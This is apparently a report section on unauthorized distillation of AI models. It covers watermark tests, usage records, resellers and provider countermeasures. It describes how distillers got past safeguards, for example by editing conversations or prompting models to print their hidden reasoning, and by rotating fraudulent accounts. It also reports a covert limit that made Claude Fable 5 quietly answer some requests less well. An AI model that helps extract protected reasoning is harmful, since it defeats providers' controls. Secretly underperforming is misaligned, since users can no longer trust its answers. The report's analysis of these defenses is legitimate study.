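Even a 2% false positive rate is too high for screening many models. If a provider tested 1,000 models, 10 of which had trained on its outputs, a test with that rate could catch all 10 but would also wrongly flag about 20 others. At the worked example's rate of 3 in 100,000, the test would probably wrongly flag none.

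### Model output on the public web

A low false-alarm rate doesn't solve the larger problem that a model can learn from a teacher even if its developer never used the teacher's API. People post chatbot answers online, researchers publish datasets of them, and crowd workers sometimes use a chatbot to write what a developer thinks is human text. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* warned in 2023 that synthetic text was spreading on the web and complicating the collection of training data. Now that text from Gemini and Claude is watermarked, newer web data will contain those watermarks. A test could therefore correctly find Claude's watermark in a model whose developer never had an Anthropic account.

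Models also learn from one another indirectly. When Rawat and colleagues applied their method to GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight models, the closest matches were DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview. The researchers suggest that all of these models may carry the influence of OpenAI's o1, so the match need not mean that OpenAI distilled its Chinese rivals. They call the result highly uncertain because they had no suitable earlier version of GPT-OSS for comparison.

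The researchers' evidence about DeepSeek-R1 is also ambiguous. They found that o1 uses unusual characters more often than other models, and that students, the models trained on its outputs, pick up this tendency. On a measure of the tendency, four known students of o1 scored between 0.06 and 0.07, and R1 scored 0.94. That fits OpenAI's allegation that DeepSeek trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. But R1's score is about 13 times the highest score among the known students, which may be partly because the researchers used a much older DeepSeek model as the reference. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which also helped fund the study, and the paper presents these results as preliminary.

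To help rule out web data as the reason a model resembles the teacher, investigators can test comparable models that trained on web data from the same period. If those models match the teacher just as closely, web data is enough to explain the resemblance. A provider could also use a separate watermark key for accounts it suspects. Finding that key's pattern in a rival's model would point to text from those accounts, although the rival could still have got the text through a reseller or a public dataset.

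### What a court or regulator would still need

A court would need someone other than the provider to run the test. Stellman (2026), in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, explains that AI companies tightly control their keys and detectors. Secrecy makes watermarks harder to remove, but it also prevents the accused company from checking the result. An independent examiner could hold the key, and the provider should have registered it before the suspect model appeared. Otherwise the provider could try many keys and report the one with the highest score. Among 100,000 random keys, about three would reach a z-score of 4 by chance.

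The examiner would also need enough access to the suspect model, a method fixed in advance and an error rate measured on similar models with known histories. Other evidence, most obviously account records, would then have to connect the text to the developer. Account records can also strengthen the test. When Sander and colleagues knew which answers the student's developer had received, they could detect training data of which only 1% was marked, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰ through an API and below 10⁻³⁰ with the parameters.

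Because these tests can detect training on very few outputs, a positive result is weak evidence of how much the student benefited. In one of Rawat and colleagues' experiments, their method identified the teacher after the student had trained on 32 of its answers. A regulator weighing a penalty, or a court assessing damages, would need separate evidence of how many outputs the developer used and what they added to the model.

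## What usage records show about unauthorized distillation

Providers' records can help show how a developer got a teacher model's outputs, which statistical tests can't do. They show which account sent each prompt, when, and how the customer paid, so a provider can sometimes trace a large set of outputs to a particular company. The provider usually can't see what that company did with the outputs afterwards. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all described such cases, though most of the public figures come from Anthropic.

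### The reported figures

OpenAI has complained publicly about distillation since early 2025. In February 2026, it told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs, according to Just Security. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* dates the accusation to February 12. That month, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described similar attempts against Gemini, including one that used about 100,000 prompts. That is small compared with the later cases, but Muennighoff and colleagues considerably improved a student model's mathematics with only 1,000 well-chosen examples.

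Anthropic published its first figures on February 23, when it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of unauthorized distillation. In June it wrote to US senators about Alibaba. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (AsiaOne, 2026), based on a copy of the letter seen by Reuters, reports that Anthropic called Alibaba's campaign the largest known attack of its kind on the company. The June figures in the table come from *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026). The September figures come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), whose last part covers distillation by seven Chinese companies.

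| Reported (2026) | Provider | Accused | Period | Exchanges | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | OpenAI | DeepSeek | – | – | – |
| February | Google | – | – | About 100,000 prompts | – |
| February | Anthropic | DeepSeek | – | Over 150,000 | About 24,000 for all three companies |
| February | Anthropic | Moonshot | – | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds |
| February | Anthropic | MiniMax | – | Over 13 million | – |
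| June | Anthropic | Alibaba | April to June | Nearly 29 million | 25,000 |
| September | Anthropic | Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in one of two main groups |
| September | Anthropic | Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| September | Anthropic | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | – |
| September | Anthropic | Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
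| September | Anthropic | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |
| September | Anthropic | SenseTime, MiniMax | – | – | – |

The five September figures total about 190 million exchanges. Adding the June figure for Alibaba would count some exchanges twice, because the two periods overlap in May and June. The September figure for Alibaba includes at least 122 million exchanges that the June figure left out, which would have taken about six weeks even at Alibaba's peak of nearly 3 million a day. The increase may reflect a surge in traffic over the summer, or Anthropic may have linked earlier traffic to Alibaba only after it sent the letter.

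The unequal periods make the companies hard to rank. Moonshot's total is nearly twice DeepSeek's, but it covers three months rather than two weeks. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, compared with about 250,000 for Moonshot. A short period may mean a company stopped quickly, or only that Anthropic could measure its traffic for a short time.

### From exchanges to training data

These figures count exchanges, not training examples. Alibaba's case most closely matches the usual idea of distillation. According to Anthropic, Alibaba collected Claude's reasoning on programming and long agent tasks, turned it into fine-tuning examples and trained its Qwen models on them. But Alibaba's staff also used Claude to build reinforcement learning environments and other research infrastructure, and Anthropic does not break down the 151 million exchanges by purpose.

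Several of the companies wanted Claude's reasoning traces, which Anthropic normally summarizes. They obtained fuller versions by wording requests to draw out the reasoning or by exploiting how the API handles reasoning from earlier exchanges.

Z.ai, known in China as Zhipu, sent Claude more than 3 million exchanges in ten days in June. In most of them, Claude cleaned up outputs the company had already collected. Z.ai also had Claude grade answers, filter training data and write tasks with solutions and tests. A single training example could therefore involve several exchanges, with one to produce an answer, another to tidy it and a third to grade it.

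Moonshot and DeepSeek also took prompts from their own customers. Anthropic found that both companies had forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests over ten days. DeepSeek selected customers who were using its models through certain programming tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code. Both companies saved exchanges for training, though Anthropic claims only that Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of them. Any exchanges Moonshot didn't save would count towards its total without adding to its training data.

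Xiaomi answered its customers with its own MiMo models, saved the conversations, and later replayed them through Claude to make training data. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered a free trial of one model partly to attract developers whose conversations it could use. The main evidence is that most of the replaying began as the trial was ending, but that timing would also fit if Xiaomi had only decided later to use data it already had.

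These practices exposed private information. Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026), a Chinese business news article, led with the leak of Chinese users' data. In one of Anthropic's examples, an engineer building a system for a large Chinese state-owned company entered internal code and working passwords from several companies into what the engineer thought was Moonshot's Kimi model. In another, DeepSeek relayed login details for a Russian government database. A provider that uses such examples as evidence has to examine the content of requests as well as the accounts that sent them.

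A rough calculation suggests how much training data the largest total could represent. Suppose that each of Alibaba's tasks took 20 exchanges, as a long programming task easily might, and that the company kept one result in four:

151 million exchanges ÷ 20 = 7.55 million tasks

7.55 million tasks ÷ 4 = about 1.9 million training examples

That is still more than twice the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to train R1's student models. The assumptions are invented, but even if the total shrank by a factor of 80, the dataset would still be large.

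### Proxy resellers

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Proxy resellers, often called "transfer stations", sell access to these customers instead. According to Anthropic, the resellers open thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen payment cards, and sometimes use API keys stolen from legitimate customers. A buyer sends prompts to the reseller, which passes them to Claude through one of these accounts and sends back the answers. US agencies say the resellers charge a fraction of the official price (SecureWorld, *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

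Resellers make distillation harder to stop and harder to attribute. When Anthropic bans one account, the reseller uses another. In February, Anthropic described a single network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with other customers' unrelated requests, so a company distilling Claude could share an account with a programmer in Shanghai fixing a website. Anthropic later found that some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from its competitors DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Counting exchanges by account would therefore attribute some of one company's traffic to another, so an accurate total for each company depends on sorting the individual requests.

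Some resellers also save their customers' exchanges and sell them. Anthropic says SenseTime bought transcripts that data vendors had obtained from third-party applications and routing services. A company that buys transcripts can train on millions of Claude's answers without prompting Claude itself. This probably explains why Anthropic gives no total for SenseTime. It also means a provider's counts can understate the amount of training data as well as overstate it.

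Anthropic also says MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company that does not disclose the connection. The service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own, and Anthropic concludes that the service exists to collect exchanges for training. That is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial, since reselling popular American models in China could also be profitable in itself.

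### Linking accounts to a company

The volume from a single account sometimes points to distillation. At Alibaba's peak, about 3,500 accounts each sent roughly 850 exchanges a day, or one every 100 seconds around the clock. But in the February cases, accounts averaged only about 700 exchanges in total, which a programmer using a coding agent heavily might exceed in a few days. A provider that examined those accounts one at a time could easily have missed the pattern.

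Anthropic therefore looked for similarities between accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent matching patterns of requests at coordinated times, which suggested that one operator was dividing the work among them. In other cases, Anthropic found that hundreds of accounts had together sent tens of thousands of prompts of the same kind, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

This kind of evidence shows that accounts belong together, but their common operator could be a reseller. To identify the company behind the requests, Anthropic used network addresses, infrastructure details and request metadata (the technical information that accompanies a prompt). Anthropic says it traced the metadata to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, it also compared the timing of requests with the company's public product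 plans. MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Other companies that had seen the same actors on their own systems supported some of Anthropic's attributions.

A match with a named researcher is much stronger evidence than a coincidence of timing. But researchers at Chinese AI companies also write ordinary software, and some of them presumably use Claude for it despite the ban. The content of the requests can help distinguish this use from distillation. Anthropic says SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to start and monitor training runs. If so, Anthropic's logs contain direct evidence of what some of the outputs were for.

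Outsiders can't inspect those logs. Anthropic expresses "high confidence" in its attributions but has published neither the matching records nor an estimate of how often its methods identify the wrong company. Some of this secrecy is justified, because the records contain customers' private data and distillers could learn what to hide from a full account of the signals. An independent auditor could examine the records in confidence, check a random sample of requests and report how many clearly served to produce training data.

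Anthropic also has an interest in what people conclude from the figures. It competes with the companies it accuses and supports restrictions on selling them advanced chips. In its February report, it argued that Chinese companies' progress depended significantly on American models and that distillation strengthened the case for those restrictions. Fortune (2026) compared the complaint with Anthropic's own $1.5 billion settlement with authors who had accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries. The settlement is relevant to the fairness of Anthropic's complaint but provides little evidence about the accuracy of its figures.

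### The joint advisory

Three US agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI, made similar accusations on September 8, 2026, two days before Anthropic's second report. Their advisory AA26-251A, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens through millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, from models including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies describe distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy and say the Chinese government was probably aware of it. As SecureWorld points out, they do not present direct evidence that the government directed it.

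The advisory covers more ways of gaining access than Anthropic's reports do. Besides resellers, the companies allegedly used cloud platforms and aggregators, which offer many providers' models in one place and can strip out information about the sender. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. The agencies accuse StepFun of spreading sessions across a pool of employee accounts. When a provider blocked one route, software switched to another.

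According to CyberInsider, the warning signs that the agencies want providers to look for include consumer subscriptions with the traffic of a large business, new accounts that reach their usage limits immediately, automated activity at all hours, and single accounts used from many network addresses. A legitimate customer running coding agents overnight could also produce some of these signs, so they justify investigating an account but don't prove distillation.

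Anthropic's list of seven companies and the agencies' list of six both include Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai. The agencies also list StepFun, while Anthropic lists Xiaomi and SenseTime. Differences in scope probably explain some of the mismatch. The agencies cover four American providers from late 2024 onwards, while Anthropic's September report covers only campaigns against Claude that Anthropic detected after February 2026. StepFun's alleged activity took place in late 2025 and early 2026, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, so much of it predates the period Anthropic covers. SenseTime bought transcripts, which may have fallen outside the agencies' focus on extraction. Xiaomi's absence from the agencies' list is harder to explain, because the company sent requests to Claude in March and April 2026. The agencies may not have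 had Anthropic's evidence when they wrote the advisory, or may have found it insufficient.

Anthropic had not accused Z.ai in February, so the company's GLM-5.2 model looked like a possible example of weak safeguards without disputed training data. Z.ai has since been accused on both lists, which makes the model much less useful for that earlier comparison.

CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that, according to U.S. agencies, DeepSeek made training data for its R1 and V3 series (the article has "R3") with four versions of Claude, two of Gemini, five of OpenAI's models and Grok 4. Most of the models that SecureWorld lists, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, came out after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. These later models could have helped with later versions of R1 and V3 but not with the original R1, so the list is weaker evidence than it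 first appears that distillation explained DeepSeek's breakthrough.

The agencies also say that Moonshot used Claude Fable 5, a more capable model than Opus, to train Kimi K3. Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* (2026) reported that the White House had made the same accusation in July. Anthropic's September report does not clearly confirm it. Anthropic says that the requests Moonshot relayed went overwhelmingly to Opus models, and it describes only one attempt on Fable, by Z.ai, which gave up because of the model's cybersecurity safeguards. The government may have other evidence, for example from resellers or intelligence sources, but it has not published it.

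Some of the advisory's evidence seems to come from the providers themselves. The agencies repeat the finding that MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours, and they cite industry disclosures about networks with tens of thousands of accounts. Both details appeared in Anthropic's February report. The advisory shows that the agencies found Anthropic's account credible on these points, but it does not independently confirm them.

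### Replies from the accused companies

The companies have said very little. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Alleges 'Industrial-Scale Distillation Attacks' On Claude By Chinese AI Companies* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had issued no official statement by February 24, the day after Anthropic's first report. Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026) reports that in June Alibaba did not respond in time to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. None of the six companies in the advisory answered requests for comment, according to The Next Web. A company may have legal reasons not to discuss its training data, so its silence is not an admission.

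Others have replied for the companies. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy called the advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI development, and China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's AI industry research institute, told Chen and Zhang that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" to protect its lead. He spoke before Anthropic accused SenseTime. The ministry and Tian both defend distillation as a common technique, and Anthropic and the US agencies agree that it is. Their defense does not address whether the companies used fraudulent accounts or passed their customers' conversations to Claude.

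## How access controls have worked in deployed products

The companies accused by Anthropic and the US agencies got access to American models despite bans on selling to them. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since tightened their controls, mostly by hiding more of their models' reasoning, filtering requests and closing accounts faster. Figures from OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that collecting reasoning traces became much harder in the second half of 2026. Final answers are still for sale, though, and some distillers have reportedly moved to Google's models.

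### Regional limits and identity checks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not offer their models in mainland China, according to Faisal's *Chinese AI Firms Are Now Distilling Google's Gemini 4* (2026). These limits are hard to enforce when other companies resell access. By November 30, 2026, eight OpenAI models and 18 Gemini models had disappeared from the international version of Baidu's Token Exchange marketplace, after people asked how the models had got there. OpenAI and Google indicated that they had not authorized the listings.

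In February 2026, Anthropic said it had strengthened identity checks for educational accounts, security research programs and start-ups, the routes that people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. Stricter checks also affect the students, researchers and small companies that these programs are meant to help. Checks at sign-up don't stop a reseller from using a stolen API key, because the key's real owner has already passed the checks.

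### Hidden reasoning

OpenAI and Anthropic withhold their models' full reasoning traces from customers. Anthropic's API returns the trace as an encrypted "thinking block". The customer's software can't read the block but sends it back with the next request, along with the rest of the conversation, so that Claude can continue its reasoning.

The companies' own tests suggest that full traces are worth protecting. Anthropic trained student models on the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Students trained on full traces scored 80.4%, and those trained on summaries scored 71.8%, according to the Chinese financial news report *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (Wallstreetcn, 2026). *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI found a similar advantage for exact traces in programming and defensive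 security work, and that the advantage persisted after a small amount of reinforcement learning.

These results seem to conflict with those of Javaheri and colleagues, whose students did about equally well after reinforcement learning whether they had trained on summaries or full traces. The tasks may explain the difference, since a summary of a long programming task can leave out many more decisions than a summary of a mathematics problem. More reinforcement learning might also have closed the gap that OpenAI found. Even in Anthropic's test, the student trained on summaries solved more than two thirds of the problems.

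Encryption alone did not keep the traces secret. Claude has to read the decrypted reasoning to use it, so a customer could edit the earlier part of a conversation and get Claude to print that reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a similar problem with its own model, in an operation that began in early July 2026. The operators manipulated conversations until the model reproduced its hidden reasoning, without breaking the company's encryption or getting into a database. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI linked the users to Moonshot.

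Developers can also get reasoning from a model without extracting its original trace. In the February cases, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. This new explanation may differ from how the model reached the answer, but it can still train a student model. Encrypting the original trace can't prevent this, so the provider has to recognize such requests.

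### Preserved thinking

Anthropic responded to the editing trick with a feature called preserved thinking. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the API now checks that a thinking block comes back with the same messages, tools and system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) that produced it.

A customer might ask Claude to repair a program and receive an answer with an encrypted block containing Claude's reasoning. If the customer then asks for another repair and leaves everything before the block unchanged, the conversation continues as usual. If the customer has rewritten the first message, the API returns an error, unless the developer has chosen to have it drop the block instead. In that case, Claude answers the edited conversation but can't reveal the earlier reasoning, because that reasoning is no longer in its input.

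A separate rule limits who can use a block. On some models, only the account that created the block can have Claude read it, or an account linked to it, such as another one in the same organization. If someone else sends the block, the API drops it and processes the rest of the request. This makes it harder for a distiller to collect conversations through one account and finish extracting the reasoning through another after a ban. It also protects private information in leaked transcripts. The two rules cover different models:

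| Model | Context check, accounts created since August 31, 2026 | Context check, older accounts | Reasoning tied to one account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Yes | No | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes | No | No |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Yes | No | Yes |

The context check also applies to customers who reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's cloud platforms. Anthropic started with new accounts because it saw the most distillation-related abuse there. Resellers with older accounts could therefore still edit conversations on four of the six models, but Anthropic closed this gap for the two newest, released in November. Anthropic also stops older, less protected models from reading the reasoning of newer ones, since a distiller could otherwise take a block of reasoning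 from a strong model and ask a weaker one to print it.

OpenAI's API has a similar check. If a customer edits an earlier message, O’Shei writes, the API drops the reasoning that followed it. OpenAI also scans the instructions that its models send to outside software, because a model could otherwise reveal its reasoning to the customer by writing it into one of those instructions.

Neither company's check affects the reasoning that a model writes in its visible answer, which a student can still learn from.

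### Classifiers and false alarms

Preserved thinking does not require judging anyone's intentions, but other controls have to distinguish distillers from ordinary customers. Anthropic uses classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests or answers for signs of misuse, and tools that look for coordinated activity across many accounts.

Anthropic's classifier against reasoning extraction has two stages. Its *next generation constitutional classifiers* explains this design as a defense against requests for dangerous information. A lightweight classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate classifier. Many false alarms are tolerable in the first stage because it doesn't refuse anything by itself. Wallstreetcn reports that the classifier against reasoning extraction has blocked attempts to have Claude translate its earlier reasoning into another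 language or write it inside particular tags.

Anthropic puts this classifier's false positive rate below 0.1%, meaning that it blocks fewer than one in 1,000 harmless requests. As in the screening of released models, even a rate that low can produce mostly wrong flags if distillers are rare. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, 100 of which belong to distillers, and a test that catches 90% of distillers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else:

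100 distillers × 90% = 90 correct flags

999,900 other accounts × 0.1% = about 1,000 wrong flags

Only about 8% of the flagged accounts would belong to distillers, so if the provider closed them all, it would cut off about 11 honest customers for every distiller.

A second test greatly reduces the number of honest customers flagged. If it confirms 90% of the flagged distillers and only 1% of the flagged honest customers, 81 distillers and about 10 honest customers remain. However, this holds only if the two tests make unrelated mistakes. Both might wrongly flag a company that runs coding agents all night.

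The number of distillers matters just as much. Anthropic attributed 25,000 accounts to Alibaba's campaign in the spring of 2026. If a million accounts included that many distillers, the first test alone would flag 22,500 of the distillers and 975 other customers, so 96% of its flags would be correct. A test reliable enough to justify bans during a large campaign could therefore become far too unreliable once most of the distillers had left.

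Mistakenly banning a customer can interrupt a whole business, which is more serious than blocking a harmless request that the customer can reword. Anthropic sets stricter usage limits for accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning. On September 24, it also resumed charging for requests blocked by safeguards with a false positive rate below 0.1%. Failed extraction attempts therefore cost money, but honest customers also pay when Anthropic wrongly blocks their requests.

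Anthropic has closed tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some less than two hours after the activity began. OpenAI bans thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week for distillation, according to DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026), an automatically written news brief. These numbers reflect how active the companies are, but resellers can replace closed accounts, so they could equally reflect the same distillers returning.

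### Covert limits on Claude Fable 5

When a provider visibly blocks a request, someone training a model on the provider's outputs learns what to change. In June 2026, Anthropic tried hiding one of its restrictions from users and reversed the decision within about a day.

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the first model in its powerful "Mythos" class for the general public. Classifiers checked for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation. If they detected one, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of sessions never triggered this fallback.

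Anthropic disclosed a different kind of limit in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, the document that describes its safety tests and restrictions. The limit applied to requests about "frontier LLM development", such as designing AI chips or building the systems that prepare and run a model's pre-training. Fable would still answer these requests, but less effectively, and users would not be told. Anthropic listed three ways to reduce the model's effectiveness: changing the user's prompt, steering the model's internal activity, or applying a small set of specially trained parameters.

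The covert limit was aimed at AI development in general, including work that had nothing to do with training on Claude's outputs, rather than at distillation. The system card, quoted at length in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, lists distillation attempts among the uses for which the safeguards were visible. Anthropic said it was worried about helping other developers build dangerous systems without comparable safeguards, though it was uncertain how serious that risk was. It also noted that its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models.

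Anthropic expected the limit to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Those requests would mostly have come from people who build or study AI models, and they criticized the limit immediately. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, objected that he could no longer trust the best available model in his field. He accepted Anthropic's right to apply visible filters and asked why it had not used one here. When a model has a hidden limit, a user who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the model failed or was limited.

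Others questioned Anthropic's motives. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, who called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolies. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for the same kind of research it was hindering elsewhere. Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, warned that the limit would also hold back medical research that depends on AI.

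On June 10, Anthropic told Fortune that it would make the safeguards visible. A spokesperson apologized and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff." The company gave a fuller explanation the next day, which Willison (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. It said that visible safeguards take time to build because they must withstand users probing them for weaknesses. Anthropic had chosen hidden safeguards, which can be narrower, to release the model quickly with few false positives. Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice each time, and the API would give a reason for each refusal.

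Anthropic warned that the visible version might block more harmless requests at first. Willison welcomed the notices but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction on AI development. There was little time to see how the new version worked, because Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on June 12 to comply with US export controls and did not restore access until July 1.

The episode involved a different restriction, but providers face the same choice with distillation. A hidden limit could lead a distiller to spend money on weak training data, but it would also leave honest customers with the same uncertainty as Fable's users. Whether the provider owes those customers an explanation is part of the wider debate about its duties.

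### Measured effects

The main results so far come from Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on October 12, which reports early evidence suggesting that the new methods reduced the amount of data harvested by distillers by around 90% to 99%. A Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), quotes the update as saying that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before. These are probably the same result, because 10 times fewer is a 90% reduction and 100 times fewer is a 99% reduction.

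If so, the result covers only hidden reasoning. Distillers could still be collecting final answers, summaries, grades and written tasks, which made up much of the activity Anthropic described in September. The figure also includes only the distillers that Anthropic can recognize, so any who learned to avoid detection would drop out of the count and make the controls look more effective than they were.

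Even a large reduction can leave a useful amount of data. A 90% to 99% reduction would leave 19,000 to 190,000 of the roughly 1.9 million training examples estimated earlier for Alibaba. That is still far more than the 1,000 that Muennighoff and colleagues used, though a leading company's model probably needs more and harder examples than their student model did.

OpenAI measured how often attempts to extract its models' reasoning succeed. In its internal tests, the success rate for reasoning from earlier requests fell from 54.0% with GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning about the current request, it fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, DoNews reports. In *Combatting adversarial distillation*, OpenAI attributes its protection to several layers, including detection, enforcement and changes to the model's training.

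These rates can be turned into a rough price. Assume that each attempt costs 20 cents, the earlier estimate for a 5,000-token answer from Claude, and that the distiller uses whichever route works best:

before: $0.20 ÷ 0.54 = about $0.37 per trace

after: $0.20 ÷ 0.009 = about $22 per trace

A dataset of 800,000 traces would then cost about $18 million instead of $300,000, while 1,000 traces would cost $22,000. Many companies could not afford large datasets at that price, but they could still afford small ones. The real price could be much lower, because this figure is an average over many methods, and a distiller would keep using the best one, which may work far better than the average. The price could also be higher, since repeated failures lead to bans.

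The later results count against Lambert's suggestion in June that providers could not fully stop these leaks without making their models less intelligent. Lambert's reason was that reasoning models have a deep tendency to write their reasoning out, but a check in the API can withhold old reasoning whatever the model is inclined to write, so the provider doesn't have to train the tendency away. Lambert also expected full protection to hurt the companies commercially, and Anthropic has since confirmed that it gave up "meaningful" revenue from trillions of tokens. At the listed prices for Claude Fable 5.2, a trillion tokens would bring in $8 million if they were all input and $40 million if they were all output.

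### The move to Gemini

Anthropic warned in its October update that distillers could turn to less protected models. Two news reports suggest this has begun. On November 26, Reuters reported that Moonshot had started distilling Google's and Meta's models because OpenAI's and Anthropic's had become harder to copy, according to Constantin. A week later, The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reported that many Chinese developers were rushing to extract capabilities from the latest Gemini models.

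Faisal writes that Google DeepMind noticed a sharp rise in unusual demand for two of these models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Neon. AIAIAI.FYI's *Chinese AI firms target Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon for distillation* (2026) cites two people who described the company's internal discussions and said it is closing suspicious accounts and preparing further measures.

If distillers have moved, Anthropic's figure of 90% to 99% overstates the reduction across the industry, because some of the data they no longer get from Claude now comes from Gemini. But the reports rely on unnamed sources, and better models could also explain part of the shift. Reuters' source said Google's and Meta's latest releases had made their models attractive, and MiniMax's earlier switch to a new Claude model shows that distillers follow new releases anyway.

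The same source said the safeguards had slowed Moonshot's work. Z.ai missed its November target for its next large model, GLM-5.5, and one person told Reuters that tougher safeguards were partly to blame. This evidence is useful because it doesn't come from a provider's own measurements. However, new US limits on renting computing power abroad took effect on November 19 and could delay the model further. The gains from distilling Gemini have reportedly been limited so far, but Google officially released Carbon and Neon only on December 2, so it is too early to judge how good a substitute they are.

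### Costs to developers, evaluators and researchers

Preserved thinking interferes with some common programming techniques. Developers of long-running agents often shorten old messages to save space, add reminders or change the available tools partway through a task. Any of these can alter the context before a thinking block and cause an error. Anthropic offers replacements for these techniques, but developers have to update their software to use them. Dropping the blocks also avoids the error but can significantly increase the number of output tokens, which the customer pays for. Users of Anthropic's own products, such as Claude Code, don't have to change anything, so outside developers bear most of the inconvenience.

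The classifiers' errors also add up for large customers. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) describes the 0.1% limit as a share of harmless cases. If each case is one request, the classifiers could wrongly block up to 100 requests a day from a company that sends 100,000.

Independent evaluators had trouble testing Fable 5 because they could not always tell which model had answered. In Claude Code, the switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 appeared only in a separate log, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter. The testing company Vals AI published two sets of scores, one in which Opus answered the questions Fable 5 refused and one in which refusals counted as failures. On GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science, Fable 5 scored 93.18% (second place) by the first method and 55.56% (94th place)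 by the second. It refused about 35% of Agents' Last Exam, a set of long practical tasks.

Most of these refusals came from the filters for biology and cybersecurity, so they don't measure the cost of controls on distillation. They do show what happens to a benchmark when a provider switches models partway through. Anthropic also required all Fable 5 users to let it keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests because this policy would have exposed its secret questions.

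Hiding reasoning also makes it harder for customers who run agents to catch mistakes. O'Shei argues that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need to read them, because a strange line of reasoning is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong. A summary may leave that reasoning out. The provider can still monitor the full trace, but a customer whose agent is about to delete the wrong files has to rely on the provider to notice.

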